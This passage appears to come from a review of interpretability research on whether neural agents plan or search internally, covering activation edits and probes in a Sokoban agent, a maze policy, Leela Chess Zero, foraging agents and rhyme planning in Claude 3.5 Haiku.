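The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists of individual examples. An agent that replaces an impossible route may have compared it with an alternative or may have corrected its only guess.

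### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They built 400 levels, each with a short and a long solution. In half of the levels the agent could take either of two paths, and in the other half it could push a box along either of two routes. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the desired first move to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

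| Edit | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Edits along the probe directions clearly worked better than random edits, and they redirected the agent for a whole level instead of a single move. But random edits worked in up to a third of cases, so a success rate without this baseline would exaggerate how much the probes had revealed.

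Taufeeque and colleagues tested single edits on ordinary hard levels. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the probe's score for a direction is p · h. They made the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen value α:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p$$

Suppose h is (1, 1), p is (2, 1) and α is 8. The score starts at 3, so the edit adds (8 − 3)/5 = 1 times p. The new activations are (3, 2), which give a score of 8.

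The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. F1 measures accuracy and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked without creating an obvious dead end.

| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Successful edits, average (%) | Successful edits, best case (%) |
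|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted the future about as well as the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the activations along it rarely changed what the agent did. If Taufeeque and colleagues had only read the activations, they might have concluded that the agent chooses its moves by first choosing a box.

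A failed edit is also hard to interpret. A small α has no effect, while a large one can push the network into a state that never occurs in play, and the agent starts to act randomly. These edits also changed only one square and left the old plan in the others, so the network had to act on contradictory information. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. A planner would do this, but so would any network that keeps recomputing its moves from the board.

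### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to examine the weights. Each layer's hidden state consists of 32 channels, where a channel is a grid of numbers that covers the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store the plan directly. For example, high values in a "box right" channel mark the squares from which the agent intends to push a box to the right. They propose that the network uses these path channels as follows:

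1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it cannot go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. When a route runs into one, the same weights carry the negative value back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.
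4. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

They tested several of these steps by intervening. When they erased the path channels' memory of earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they removed the connections by which two directions suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active together.

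The account also explains why the original agent cannot solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Its routes fade as they get longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 without retraining.

It also casts doubt on some of the earlier failed edits. The probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the agent's path channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% figure is probably too low, because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the next move only when it is not.

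### How close this comes to search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan in the activations. In the 2025 work, a partly different team reached the opposite conclusion and presented the agent as an existing example of a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

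Much of the later evidence supports the change of mind, because it shows the network doing things that an amortized policy like controller D does not do. The network builds several routes at once, and the weights that extend them encode where each push would take a box. It drops routes that hit a wall and resolves conflicts between the rest.

The weak point is how the network chooses among routes. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a head start on two routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces the reward. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to choose the route that connects soonest and most strongly. It usually finds short routes only because they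 take less time to complete.

So the agent compares routes without adding up the reward each would bring. Whether it satisfies Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether the strength of a route's activation counts as an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues think it resembles one, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. On a stricter reading, the competition between routes could merely approximate an objective that the network does not represent anywhere. On either reading, the agent generates and discards alternatives while it plays, which a behavioural test could not have shown.

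The mechanism also confirms the worry about thinking time. Routes grow by a limited number of squares per tick, so extra ticks would help even in a level with only one possible route, where the agent has nothing to compare.

The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, and small changes that should not matter sometimes alter which plan it chooses. The researchers found the main components in four other separately trained networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether general-purpose agents learn to plan in less tidy environments.

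### Editing the goal of a maze network

Researchers can redirect an agent by editing its network's activations without showing that it performs search. In the 2023 paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' cheese experiments and identified eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. By changing a few activations in these channels, sometimes only one, they could make the mouse head for a different part of the maze. Their control was partial because other parts of the network also influenced where the mouse went.

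The experiment shows that the network represents a goal location that an experimenter can move, which the earlier tests with real cheese could not establish. But an agent doesn't need to search to have such a representation. The compass (C), the amortized policy (D) and the planner (E) would all head for a false position if someone overwrote the green square's position inside them. The Sokoban edits are more informative because they changed the route while the target stayed the same.

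### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines a policy network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the tree search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, so researchers cannot test it by giving it more time per move. But it processes each square of the board separately, so they can look for information about a future move at the square where that move would end.

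Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In each, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. They then changed a small detail of the position, ran the network on the altered board, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board.

In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. The researchers found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this connection, a single number, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the third move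 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current move. Jenner and colleagues point out that they followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines, as search would require.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the seventh move, where the signal becomes faint, and looked for evidence that the network compares alternative lines of play. In the 609 puzzles used, there were two good first moves, and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

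A planner that weighs two lines would respond in this way, but so might a network that judges each first move separately, using learned patterns that include typical follow-ups. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely favours the others. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the activity of a newer Leela network into simpler features, removed these one at a time, and recorded which other features and moves were affected. The features that support different candidate moves form largely parallel pathways. This may be because the network evaluates several moves at once, but it could also result from the network's design, which calculates a score for each move from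 its start and end squares.

In one position, the network gave a checkmating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such errors are common. For each layer, they read out the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but below another move by the end. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

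The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. They suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that threats from the opponent had less influence on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

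An agent therefore won't necessarily follow a plan found inside its network. An experimenter who finds look-ahead in the middle layers still has to check what the final layers do with its output.

### Predicting where a forager will go

Decoding an agent's future from its network is weaker evidence of planning if nobody edits the decoded representation. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe recurrent agents that must survive in a 96-by-96 grid with scattered food, water and predators. The agents see only their surroundings, and the food runs out and grows back slowly. After each death, an agent starts again in a new arena.

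The agents first explored in loops that returned to the starting point, then moved more directly between patches of food they had already found. Their choice of patch depended on how recently they had visited it and how much food it had provided. A decoder given an agent's hidden state could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. Training had rewarded the agents for keeping track of their current position but had included no objective for predicting future positions.

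Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of planning and argue that it would have been hard to detect from behaviour alone. But a decoder can also predict the future of an agent that has no plan. In the five-by-five maze, the direction table (B) stores one move per cell, so the agent's present position determines its whole route. A decoder that learned the table could predict every cell the agent would visit, although nothing in the agent represents a future cell. The foragers knew their own position and moved in regular patterns, which may explain part of the decoder's success.

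A useful baseline would be a decoder that receives only the agent's position, recent movements and known patches of food. If a decoder given the hidden state predicted the future much better than this, the hidden state would have to contain other information, such as a chosen destination. Editing that destination and watching where the agent goes would then test whether the stored destination guides behaviour. The researchers describe no such edit.

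### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks candidate rhymes before it begins a line of verse, although it writes one token at a time and could pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. In their main example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

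When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they also inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The model also changed the earlier words so that they led naturally to the new ending. The edit altered a whole sequence of actions, as the Sokoban edits did.

This experiment meets more of the conditions for search than decoding alone would, because the model had two candidates available and used one to guide what it wrote. It does not show how the model chose between them. The model may have chosen "rabbit" because the word was more strongly associated with the first line, which mentioned a carrot, without comparing the lines that the two words would produce. The explanation is also local, as Taufeeque and colleagues note about this kind of work. It comes from the effects of edits on particular prompts, whereas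 an analysis of weights, like theirs, applies to every input.
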